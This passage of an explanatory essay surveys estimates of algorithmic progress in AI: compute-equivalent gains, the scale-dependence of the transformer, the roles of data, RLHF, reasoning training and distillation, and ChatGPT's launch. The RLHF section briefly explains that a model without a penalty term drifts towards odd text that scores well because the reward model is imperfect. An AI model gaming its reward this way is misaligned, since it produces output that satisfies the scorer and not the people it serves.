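and similarly for N, with a different rate. A model from 2022 then behaves as if it had more data and more parameters than an identical model from 2015. They fitted about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that predicted held-out models well. By their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

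When the team pooled the ten versions that predicted best, the median halving time was slightly shorter, at 7.8 months. Extrapolating from the pooled estimates gave a total algorithmic gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Compute grew roughly a million-fold over the same period, so it accounts for about 6 of the 10.3 powers of ten in the combined growth, a little under two thirds. Ho's team also calculated the shares using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. By this method, compute and data accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance, and algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent.

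The same data gave the transformer a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, about a fifth of the total gain from algorithms on a logarithmic scale. The confidence interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7, so the data show little more than that the transformer helped substantially. In Ho's equation, the transformer lowers reducible loss by the same percentage at every size, so the estimated gain hardly changes with compute, from 6.6 at 10²² operations to 7.2 at 10²⁵. The estimate therefore could not have captured an advantage that grows steeply with compute.

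Ho and colleagues acknowledged that nobody has directly observed a 22,000-fold gain. That would have required training an early design with an enormous amount of compute, or matching a huge model's performance with a tiny one. They also warned that some recent methods might give little or no benefit in small models, and that their data could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

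Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic objection. Ho's equation assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods, although some companies' methods are clearly better. Developers also choose how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with the best methods also use the most data, the equation attributes improvements from the methods to the data and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress. But a company with better methods might already be ahead and not collect more data, in which case the equation underestimates the value of data and overestimates the rate of algorithmic progress.

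Whitfill found some evidence for the second kind of error. The exponent β in the scaling law measures how much additional data helps. It is around 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the method stays the same, but around 0.04 in Ho's fit. Ho's team calculated the rate of progress by dividing by β, so a value nine times too small inflates the rate ninefold.

This would be a drastic correction because it applies to the growth rate rather than the total. At a ninth of the speed, a 22,000-fold gain shrinks to about threefold. Later experiments found larger gains even with tiny models, so the true error is probably smaller. Whitfill called the ninefold figure a first-pass estimate and said that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 per cent a year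 was estimated as 16.5 per cent or 93 per cent, depending on the direction of the error. Whitfill mainly recommended running experiments, in which researchers can change the method while keeping everything else the same.

### Estimates from experiments

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted inventions by whether they help at every scale. Some make training more efficient by about the same factor however much computing power is used. Others, which most researchers now call scale-dependent innovations, help little or even hurt in small models and are useful only in large ones.

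The team tested several changes on copies of GPT-2 with up to 165 million parameters. Three changes that they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5: layer normalisation, a newer way to mark token positions, and FlashAttention, which uses memory more efficiently when calculating attention. This figure may be too high, since FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations. The changes they expected to depend on scale made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one.

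Sanderson and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at 20 to 50 times, based on the 2017 translation results rather than an experiment of their own. The upper figure compares the big transformer with an ensemble of convolutional translators that used about 50 times as much compute. The best single rival used only about five times as much, although it scored lower. Josephson, one of the team, estimates in the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that scale-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain, and notes that nearly all of those the team found were the transformer and its derivatives.

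The most direct experiments on language models are in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The team began with ablations on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on ordinary web text. In each ablation, they changed one component back to an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

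| Modern choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each layer | Normalising them after | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position markers | Sine and cosine markers | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

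None of these changes doubles efficiency, and together they gave less than the individual figures suggest. The team expected the modern transformer to be 3.55 times more efficient than a "retro" version with four components reverted at once, but it was only 1.33 times more efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts no longer fit the old engine. The test therefore exaggerates how much the new engine matters. Including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, they expected a 21.7-fold total gain and measured a 7.9-fold one. Allowing for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenisers would still leave the total under 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

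They then tested whether the missing gain appears with more computing power. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each type. The modern transformer was 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and 29 times more efficient at a loss of 4.4. Models with these losses are poor, with perplexities of about 200 and 81, but the gap widened quickly over a fairly small range.

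This is because the two losses fall at different rates as compute (C) increases. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, the team found that the transformer's loss fell as C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's as C^(−0.067). If the transformer gets ten times more compute, the LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times more, to match it. The transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its compute. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the changes made since 2017 had little effect on how well the design scales.

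To estimate the gain in full-sized models, Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They also calculated, without new training runs, what developers gained by switching from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data to Hoffmann's. This is scale-dependent as well, because the two rules give increasingly different advice as budgets grow. The base-10 logarithms show each factor's share of the total:

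| Source of the gain | Factor | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

Measured in logarithms, the transformer's share is 72 per cent (2.55 out of 3.53), and scale-dependent innovations together make up 88 per cent. Logarithms are a reasonable convention here, but not the only one. Without the transformer, the total would fall from 3,360 to about 10, so one could equally say that more than 99 per cent of the gain depended on it. Without Hoffmann's rule, the total would fall to about 900, a loss of 73 per cent. Percentages calculated this way add up to far more than 100.

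### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The biggest weakness of this result is that it relies on a long extrapolation. The largest training runs used around 10¹⁷ operations, so the team had to extend its lines by about five powers of ten to reach 2023 budgets. Over that range, a small error in the slope becomes a very large error in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the fitted coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

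The total has also changed between versions of the study. The abstract on the website of the International Conference on Machine Learning gives 6,930, while an earlier version implied more than 20,000. The share due to scale-dependent innovations has stayed close to 90 per cent, so it seems more reliable than any of the totals.

Other parts of the design could push the estimate in either direction. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues say that thorough tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's exponent. This is a serious possibility, because Melis's team had found in 2017 that a well-tuned LSTM did much better than published scores suggested. The LSTM they tested was also a plain one, with a single layer and none of the transformer techniques that Chen's team had successfully added to GNMT. But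 the models read passages of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan's team had found that LSTMs fall further behind on later tokens, so longer passages might have favoured the transformer more.

Gundlach and colleagues took a constant twofold gain for mixture of experts from earlier studies, which probably understates it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one estimate of a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and another of a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, both still rising with compute. The estimates disagree badly, but both suggest that mixture of experts belongs with the scale-dependent innovations, which would bring the total closer to Ho's 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues think the current 6.5-fold gap could come from better data, better tokenisers, errors in the exponents or many small innovations that they did not test.

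### Why the rate depends on the comparison

The speed of algorithmic progress is also ambiguous, because the gains from an algorithm can depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how fast algorithms would appear to improve at a hypothetical company that trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with the same design but a growing compute budget. Measured against an LSTM, efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year, because compute budgets grow about fourfold a year and the transformer's lead widens with them. Measured against an ordinary dense transformer, which has no separate experts, the efficiency advantage stays at a factor of two, so the growth rate is zero.

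Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 63 per cent is how much worse off we would be each year if we still used LSTMs, while the zero means that the company's methods have not improved. Most people who hear that algorithms are improving by some percentage a year will assume that somebody keeps finding better ones, and the comparison with an LSTM can't show that.

The measured gain from a better algorithm depends on which older model it is compared with. Hernandez and Brown found that the 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a recurrent translator from 2014, but only 9 times less to match GNMT, a recurrent translator from 2016. Part of the 61-fold reduction therefore came from earlier improvements to recurrent networks.

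One way to reduce the ambiguity is to hold compute constant. Using an earlier version of the Gundlach study, Forethought calculated that if compute followed its historical path, algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient from 2017 to 2025, doubling in efficiency about every 7 months. If compute stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, they became 155 times more efficient, doubling about every 13 months. Even the slower rate overstates progress, since almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. A team that already had transformers in 2017 would have seen very little progress at that scale.

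### How fast are algorithms improving now?

Anson Ho, co-lead author of the 2024 study, reviewed the estimates in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. Ho counts both better algorithms and better data as software progress. Ho's best guess is that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability about 10-fold every year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This estimate includes post-training, which the 2024 study left out.

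The estimates are uncertain because the evidence is thin. One common method compares the training compute of two models of similar ability released at different times. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, a year's gain would be 5¹²-fold, or about 244 million-fold. Ho discards such cases, but with only a few pairs of models to choose from, discarding one can change the average a lot. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), an earlier study that Ho co-wrote, also found a very wide range of rates. It had too few suitable models to test whether the gains depended on scale.

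Ho also doubts that algorithms alone could improve that fast. OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before DeepSeek-V3. If algorithms had become 10 times more efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, but the two designs are recognisably similar. Ho suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, and much of the rest from running a few scale-dependent innovations with more compute. Ho accepts the Gundlach study as evidence for scale-dependence but calls its extrapolation heroic. But scale-dependence can't easily explain why models have recently improved without much growth in training compute.

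*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a slower estimate, reporting that the compute needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Ho's 10-fold a year would give a 10-million-fold drop over the same seven years. But the 700-fold figure covers only pretraining and one modest level of loss, whereas Ho's guess covers everything that helps a model do well on benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues say a full accounting would include what models can do and how the gains change with scale.

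Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion if AI systems take over AI research, with the systems improving AI algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. Forecasters judge the chances partly from these figures on how quickly algorithms have improved. If that improvement depended on growing compute, it would slow down once compute stopped growing. Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely for this reason, though still possible.

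In a November 2026 reply, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, agrees that the effect exists but expects it to be small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which leaves little time for compute to grow between comparisons. His example uses invented numbers and a longer gap of one year. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations, and in 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10²⁵. It estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so the measured gain is about 3.3. To remove the effect of growing compute, the company should instead use the 2026 methods to train a model on the 2025 budget of 10²⁵. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5, which is still most of the measured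 3.3.

The measurements by Gundlach's team give some support to Davidson. If a company went from the retro transformer to the modern one while tripling its compute, the exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 imply that scale would inflate the measured gain by only about 5 per cent. The inflation would be much larger in a year when a company adopted something as scale-dependent as the transformer, and nobody outside the companies knows how scale-dependent the latest methods are, especially reinforcement learning. Davidson is also guessing how companies do the calculation, and asks them to publish figures that would settle it.

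### Ideas and scale are not separate contributions

If an innovation makes training twice as efficient at every scale, its logarithm adds to that of compute, and we can say how much each contributed. The transformer is different because it changed the exponent that relates performance to compute. On a log scale, its advantage is the difference in exponents multiplied by the logarithm of compute, and a product can't be split between its two factors, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its length. The Shapley value assigns credit by averaging over the orders in which the two improvements could be added, which is fair to both, but the resulting split is a convention.

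The gains from the transformer and from more compute depended on each other. According to the fitted exponents, a ten-million-fold increase in compute would have cut an LSTM's reducible loss to about 34 per cent of its starting value, and a transformer's to about 22 per cent. Most of the improvement would therefore have happened with an LSTM, but if the extrapolation holds, matching the transformer at 2023 budgets would have taken hundreds of times more compute. Without the growth in compute, the transformer would have saved only a factor of about 8 in compute at the small end of Gundlach's experiments, and it would probably have been remembered as a good design for translation.

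Finding better algorithms also depends on computing power. A small laboratory that tests an idea that only helps at large scale may see no benefit and drop it, so the people most likely to recognise such an idea are those who have the computing power for large experiments. Forethought argues that big discoveries also become hard to miss once compute is plentiful. If nobody had thought of the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scale that somebody would soon notice.

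## Where do new data and new training methods fit?

Attempts to attribute AI progress to algorithms and computing power leave a good deal of it unexplained. Much of the rest seems to come from better training data and new ways of training models after pretraining. Neither clearly fits the new-idea, scale or wide-use tests for a breakthrough, and some researchers think data explains more of the history of AI than architectures or chips do.

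### The argument that data comes first

In a 2016 essay on the website Edge, *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross took six famous advances and worked out how old the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each were when the advance happened.

| Advance | Algorithm and its age | Dataset and its age |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles, 3 years |
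| Deep Blue, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, under a year |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents, 1 year |
| GoogLeNet on ImageNet, 2014 | Convolutional network, 25 years | ImageNet, 4 years |
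| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 years | A collection of over 50 Atari games, 2 years |

At the time of each breakthrough, the algorithms behind it were on average 18 years old and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that putting more effort into datasets might speed up breakthroughs by an order of magnitude.

Six cases are few, and Wissner-Gross chose which algorithm and which dataset to count. The choice looks wrong for Deep Blue. The program used grandmaster games mainly to guide its opening moves, and its designers set most of the weights in its evaluation function by hand. Its chips were new in 1997, so a hardware column would have shown a shorter gap than the data column does.

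Jack Morris, a researcher at Cornell University, extended the argument to language models in *There Are No New Ideas in AI… Only New Datasets* (2025). Morris matched four advances with sources of data: AlexNet with ImageNet, the transformer and its successors with the text of the web, chatbots with people's judgements of answers, and reasoning models with automatic checkers such as calculators and compilers. The basic ways of learning, from examples and from rewards, were decades old. Morris expects the next advance to come from another new source, perhaps video or robots.

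Web text fits this pattern worst. Google already had 1.8 trillion tokens of it in 2005, six times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-3, but the statistical models of the time could do far less with it. Morris's argument is stronger for human judgements and automatic checkers, which language models had hardly used before. Patel (2026) takes a similar view of recent years in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubting that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data and arguing that developers have mostly given them broader and better data.

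Comparisons between particular models seem to support this. Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 (2023) but scores far higher on most benchmarks. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages. Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on a great deal of mathematics, code and exam-style questions, much of it synthetic, meaning other models wrote it. Laboratories also pay people for such material. By 2025 Scale AI and Surge AI, which hire doctors, programmers and other experts to write questions and worked answers, each had revenue of around a billion dollars a year.

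Qwen3 trained on about 36 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion. More text means more training compute, so both the quality of the data and the amount of compute changed between the two models. To separate their effects, someone has to hold the compute fixed and change only the text.

### How much is better data worth?

Patel and Han published *Pretraining progress is mostly data* with Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published recipe for building and training a model, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public collection of training text, then trained combinations of the two from scratch. They ranked the results by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because they could not compare losses between models that had learned from different text.

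Better data between 2019 and 2025 gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 at 10¹⁹ operations, and better recipes gave a gain of 3.7. The 2019 text, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The 2025 text came from a far larger web crawl, filtered by a classifier trained to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

If the two gains were fully independent, they would combine to about 44-fold. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over the six years. They still call the gains mostly independent, because adding a data effect and a recipe effect accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in the benchmark scores. But the shortfall, when measured in compute, resembles the one Gundlach's team found when combining several improvements to the transformer.

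The choice of benchmark also matters. Models trained on The Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to the test, since training on patents does little to help a model answer English multiple-choice questions. Different training text would probably have done well on a programming test.

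The models were also tiny, with about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters most at this size, because a small model has too few parameters to use any on poor text, while a very large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think it helped mainly by keeping very large training runs stable and affordable, which an experiment on small models can't measure.

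*DataComp-LM* (2024), an earlier and larger study, suggests that past gains from new data were less dramatic. Li, Fang and colleagues set up a competition in which the training recipe stays fixed and entrants change only the text. They supplied 240 trillion tokens of web pages and ran 416 baseline experiments on models with up to 7 billion parameters. On their graph of benchmark score against compute, most of the historical web datasets lie within a factor of three of one another in compute. Switching from one standard dataset to another in 2023 would therefore usually have been worth at most a threefold increase in compute.

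The team's own dataset did much better. They trained a simple classifier to recognise answers to instructions, many of them written by GPT-4, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. They kept the tenth of pages that most resembled these. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens from these pages scored 64 per cent on the MMLU exam questions, nearly as much as Meta's Llama 3 model of similar size, and took 6.6 times less compute to train.

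These results can be reconciled with the 12-fold gain if most of it came late, when researchers began to filter text with classifiers, and if OpenWebText was an unusually poor starting point because it was so small. Both studies also ranked datasets by benchmark scores, while Gundlach's team, which found that data could account for little of its total gain, measured progress by the loss on web text. Replacing random pages with textbook-like ones may raise a model's exam scores a lot without improving that loss. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho concedes that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer for gains that come mostly from data.

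### Learning from people's preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues published an influential version in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* in June 2017, the same month as the transformer paper. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons, in which people watched two short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip.

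Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of many other prompts. From these rankings the team trained a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r such that

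probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Finally, the language model answered more prompts, and the program adjusted its parameters to raise

r(answer) − β × ln(p(new) / p(old))

Here p(new) is the probability the model now gives its answer, p(old) is the probability before this stage began, and β is a small constant. The second term penalises answers that were very unlikely before this stage. Without it, the model tends to drift towards odd text that scores well because the reward model is imperfect.

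The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was about 135 times larger. They preferred answers from an InstructGPT model the same size as GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 had good examples in its prompt. Tuning this larger model from GPT-3 took less than 2 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3.

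People can prefer the answers of a less capable model. The small model had far less knowledge than GPT-3, but it did what the prompt asked instead of rambling. The tuned models also did worse on some standard tests, including French-to-English translation, until the team mixed some ordinary pretraining back into the tuning.

InstructGPT did a great deal to make language models usable, but it does badly on all three tests. Its method was five years old, it used little compute, and until ChatGPT came out, only developers who paid for OpenAI's models had access to it.

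### Reasoning models

Reasoning models also learn from rewards, but the rewards come mainly from automatic checks. A transformer does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so a model that must answer at once can't do much calculation first. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more arithmetic and build on its partial results. By 2022, researchers had shown that prompting a model to write out these steps, called a chain of thought, improved its answers. But pretraining gives a model little practice at noticing a mistake halfway through and starting again.

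Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from practice, without anyone having to write down what good reasoning looks like. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and a program finds that four of the final answers are correct. Correct attempts get a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The training program makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences, then moves on to another problem.

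OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, appeared in September 2024. GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the 2024 problems on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and o1 solved 74 per cent on a single attempt. OpenAI has described the training only in general terms, as large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the first convincing results to the middle of 2023 and writes that they persuaded the team it could scale the method up. More than a year therefore passed between the internal discovery and the product.

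*DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, described how DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3, with rewards for correct answers and for following the required format. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent and its answers grew longer. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of the reasoning stage at $294,000, compared with about $6 million for the base model.

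In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that reasoning training raised benchmark scores by about as much as developers would usually get from ten times more pretraining compute. Ho's team had earlier estimated a roughly similar gain, 7.2-fold, for the transformer. The reasoning estimate applies to benchmarks with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and science, and leaves out the cost of running the models, which is higher because they write so much before they answer.

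### GPT-4o and o3

More direct evidence appeared in November 2026. Pachocki proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that laboratories agree on limits to AI development based partly on pretraining loss, and published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Critics soon pointed to two models with roughly equal losses but very different abilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3 and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning, but does not say who produced the scores.

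The comparison comes from Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki dated 4 December. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. The scores are Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists these figures from the post:

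| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three losses probably match because the models share a base. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*, GPT-4o was the base for both o1 and o3. If so, the comparison is close to an ablation that holds pretraining fixed and changes the later training. GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss, gained 10 points over GPT-4o, while the first reasoning model gained 15.5 points with no improvement in loss.

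Kaplan has an interest in the outcome, since any limit on pretraining would also affect Anthropic. But the scores hold up in Epoch AI's own version of the index, which gives o1 142.67 and o3 147.06. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Three successive Claude Sonnet models scored 130, 133 and 140, with almost no change in loss. Their losses can't be compared directly with OpenAI's because each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

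In a list of caveats that Mint's *Explained* reproduces, Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. But he thinks pretraining creates the abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning draw them out. On this view, GPT-4o's base model already had the abilities seen in o3.

Some evidence supports him. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 worked solutions, and it beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics. A thousand examples can hardly teach much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Hashimoto similarly argues in *Back to the future*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, that simple algorithms work well for instruction-following with the right data. Pachocki also says that OpenAI's models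 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics only after their loss reached about 0.76, which suggests that pretraining still determines much of what reasoning can achieve.

But drawing out an ability can be the hard part. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. The tokeniser changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort that longer comparison, because loss is an average per token and the new tokeniser divides text differently. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 does not have this problem.

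### Distillation

Distillation passes abilities from one model, the teacher, to another, the student, and shows how hard it is to tell a data gain from a training gain. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the modern form in 2015, training a small network to match the probabilities that a large one gave to every possible answer. With language models, developers often just train the student on text the teacher wrote.

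DeepSeek used R1 as a teacher, training student models on the text it wrote. Suppose the question is how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. The teacher writes that there are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, then subtracts the 6 multiples of 15 it counted twice to get 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. A program checks the answer and keeps the whole text as synthetic data. The student then learns to predict that text token by token, as in pretraining, including the correction for double counting.

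DeepSeek used about 800,000 such examples, most of them involving reasoning, to train an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, which then solved 72.6 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same model, the model solved 47.0 per cent. Training on a larger model's outputs therefore worked much better than direct reinforcement learning for this model.

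Distillation also makes it much cheaper to run a model as capable as older ones. By one estimate, the algorithmic efficiency of running models improves about threefold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of this to distillation from better and better teachers. Distillation may also partly explain how Chinese laboratories keep up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts these laboratories six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the leaders so closely. However, the article warns that people use "distillation" loosely. Copying proven techniques and buying similar training tasks also help followers.

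DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model improved by training on data generated by a teacher model. DeepSeek could produce that data only because it had trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, which worked only because the company had already spent about $6 million on pretraining. Counting the student as a data breakthrough would ignore how DeepSeek got the data.

### More categories, or none?

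A separate test for data would be fairly easy to define. A dataset would pass if it gave a large measured gain with the training recipe and compute held fixed, as in the experiments by Li's team and by Patel and Han. ImageNet and the classifier-filtered web text would have a good claim to passing. The main difficulty is that which dataset does best depends on the benchmark, as happened with the Pile.

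Training methods are harder to separate. Morris files RLHF under data because it uses human judgements, while most researchers would call it an algorithm, and both descriptions are accurate. A test for training methods would also overlap with the new-idea test, which RLHF had arguably passed in 2017. InstructGPT gets no credit for making an older idea work on a large language model, and AlexNet likewise gets none for making older ideas work. A fifth category would therefore help less than broadening the new-idea test to include the first convincing demonstration of an idea.

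The other option is to drop the categories and record what changed in each advance and what stayed the same. From Gopher to Chinchilla, DeepMind kept the compute about the same but divided it differently between parameters and text. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI apparently kept the same pretraining and added reinforcement learning. Wide use would go on a separate list because it is a result of an advance. This method seems more accurate, but it needs information that companies rarely release. OpenAI published o3's loss about 19 months after releasing the model. Until then, outside analyses such as the AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* could offer only a best guess at which of OpenAI's models shared a base.

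## Was ChatGPT a breakthrough?

ChatGPT easily passes the wide-use test but does badly on the other two. Its developers said its abilities hardly differed from those of models outside programmers had been using for months. Whether wide use is enough to make it a breakthrough depends partly on what counts as use, because trying a chatbot once is very different from reorganising a business around it.

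### The release of 30 November 2022

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, a model it had tuned with human feedback to follow instructions. OpenAI started from a GPT-3.5 model, an updated version of GPT-3 that had finished training early that year. It tuned this model in nearly the same way as InstructGPT, but with different data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT examples, converted into dialogue.

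The post illustrates the effect with a user's question about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that Columbus had been very excited to visit. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to imagine the trip anyway.

Developers already had most of this technology through OpenAI's API, which lets programmers connect a model to their own software. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, added that scores on standard benchmarks did not differ much between ChatGPT and those models. Few people outside the industry have heard of davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model tuned with human feedback, which OpenAI gave developers the same week it released ChatGPT,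 according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*.

ChatGPT was free and needed no programming, and users could reply to its answers. Schulman said that it guessed people's intentions more readily and that they could get what they wanted by going back and forth. People's first requests often leave something out, but most benchmarks can't measure how well a model handles this, because they pose complete questions and allow one attempt.

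OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular. According to techyes (2024), they had considered narrower tools for meetings, writing or coding, and Schulman argued for keeping the chatbot general. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, according to a press account quoted in Willison (2023). The highest guess was 100,000, but OpenAI's president announced a million users after five days. A few months later, Leike still could not explain why it had spread so fast.

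The best-known user figures for ChatGPT are estimates from the investment bank UBS, not from OpenAI. ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) gives the bank's estimate of 57 million users by the end of December. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reports that UBS used web-traffic data from Similarweb to estimate 100 million monthly users in January. TikTok took about nine months to reach that number, and Instagram took two and a half years.

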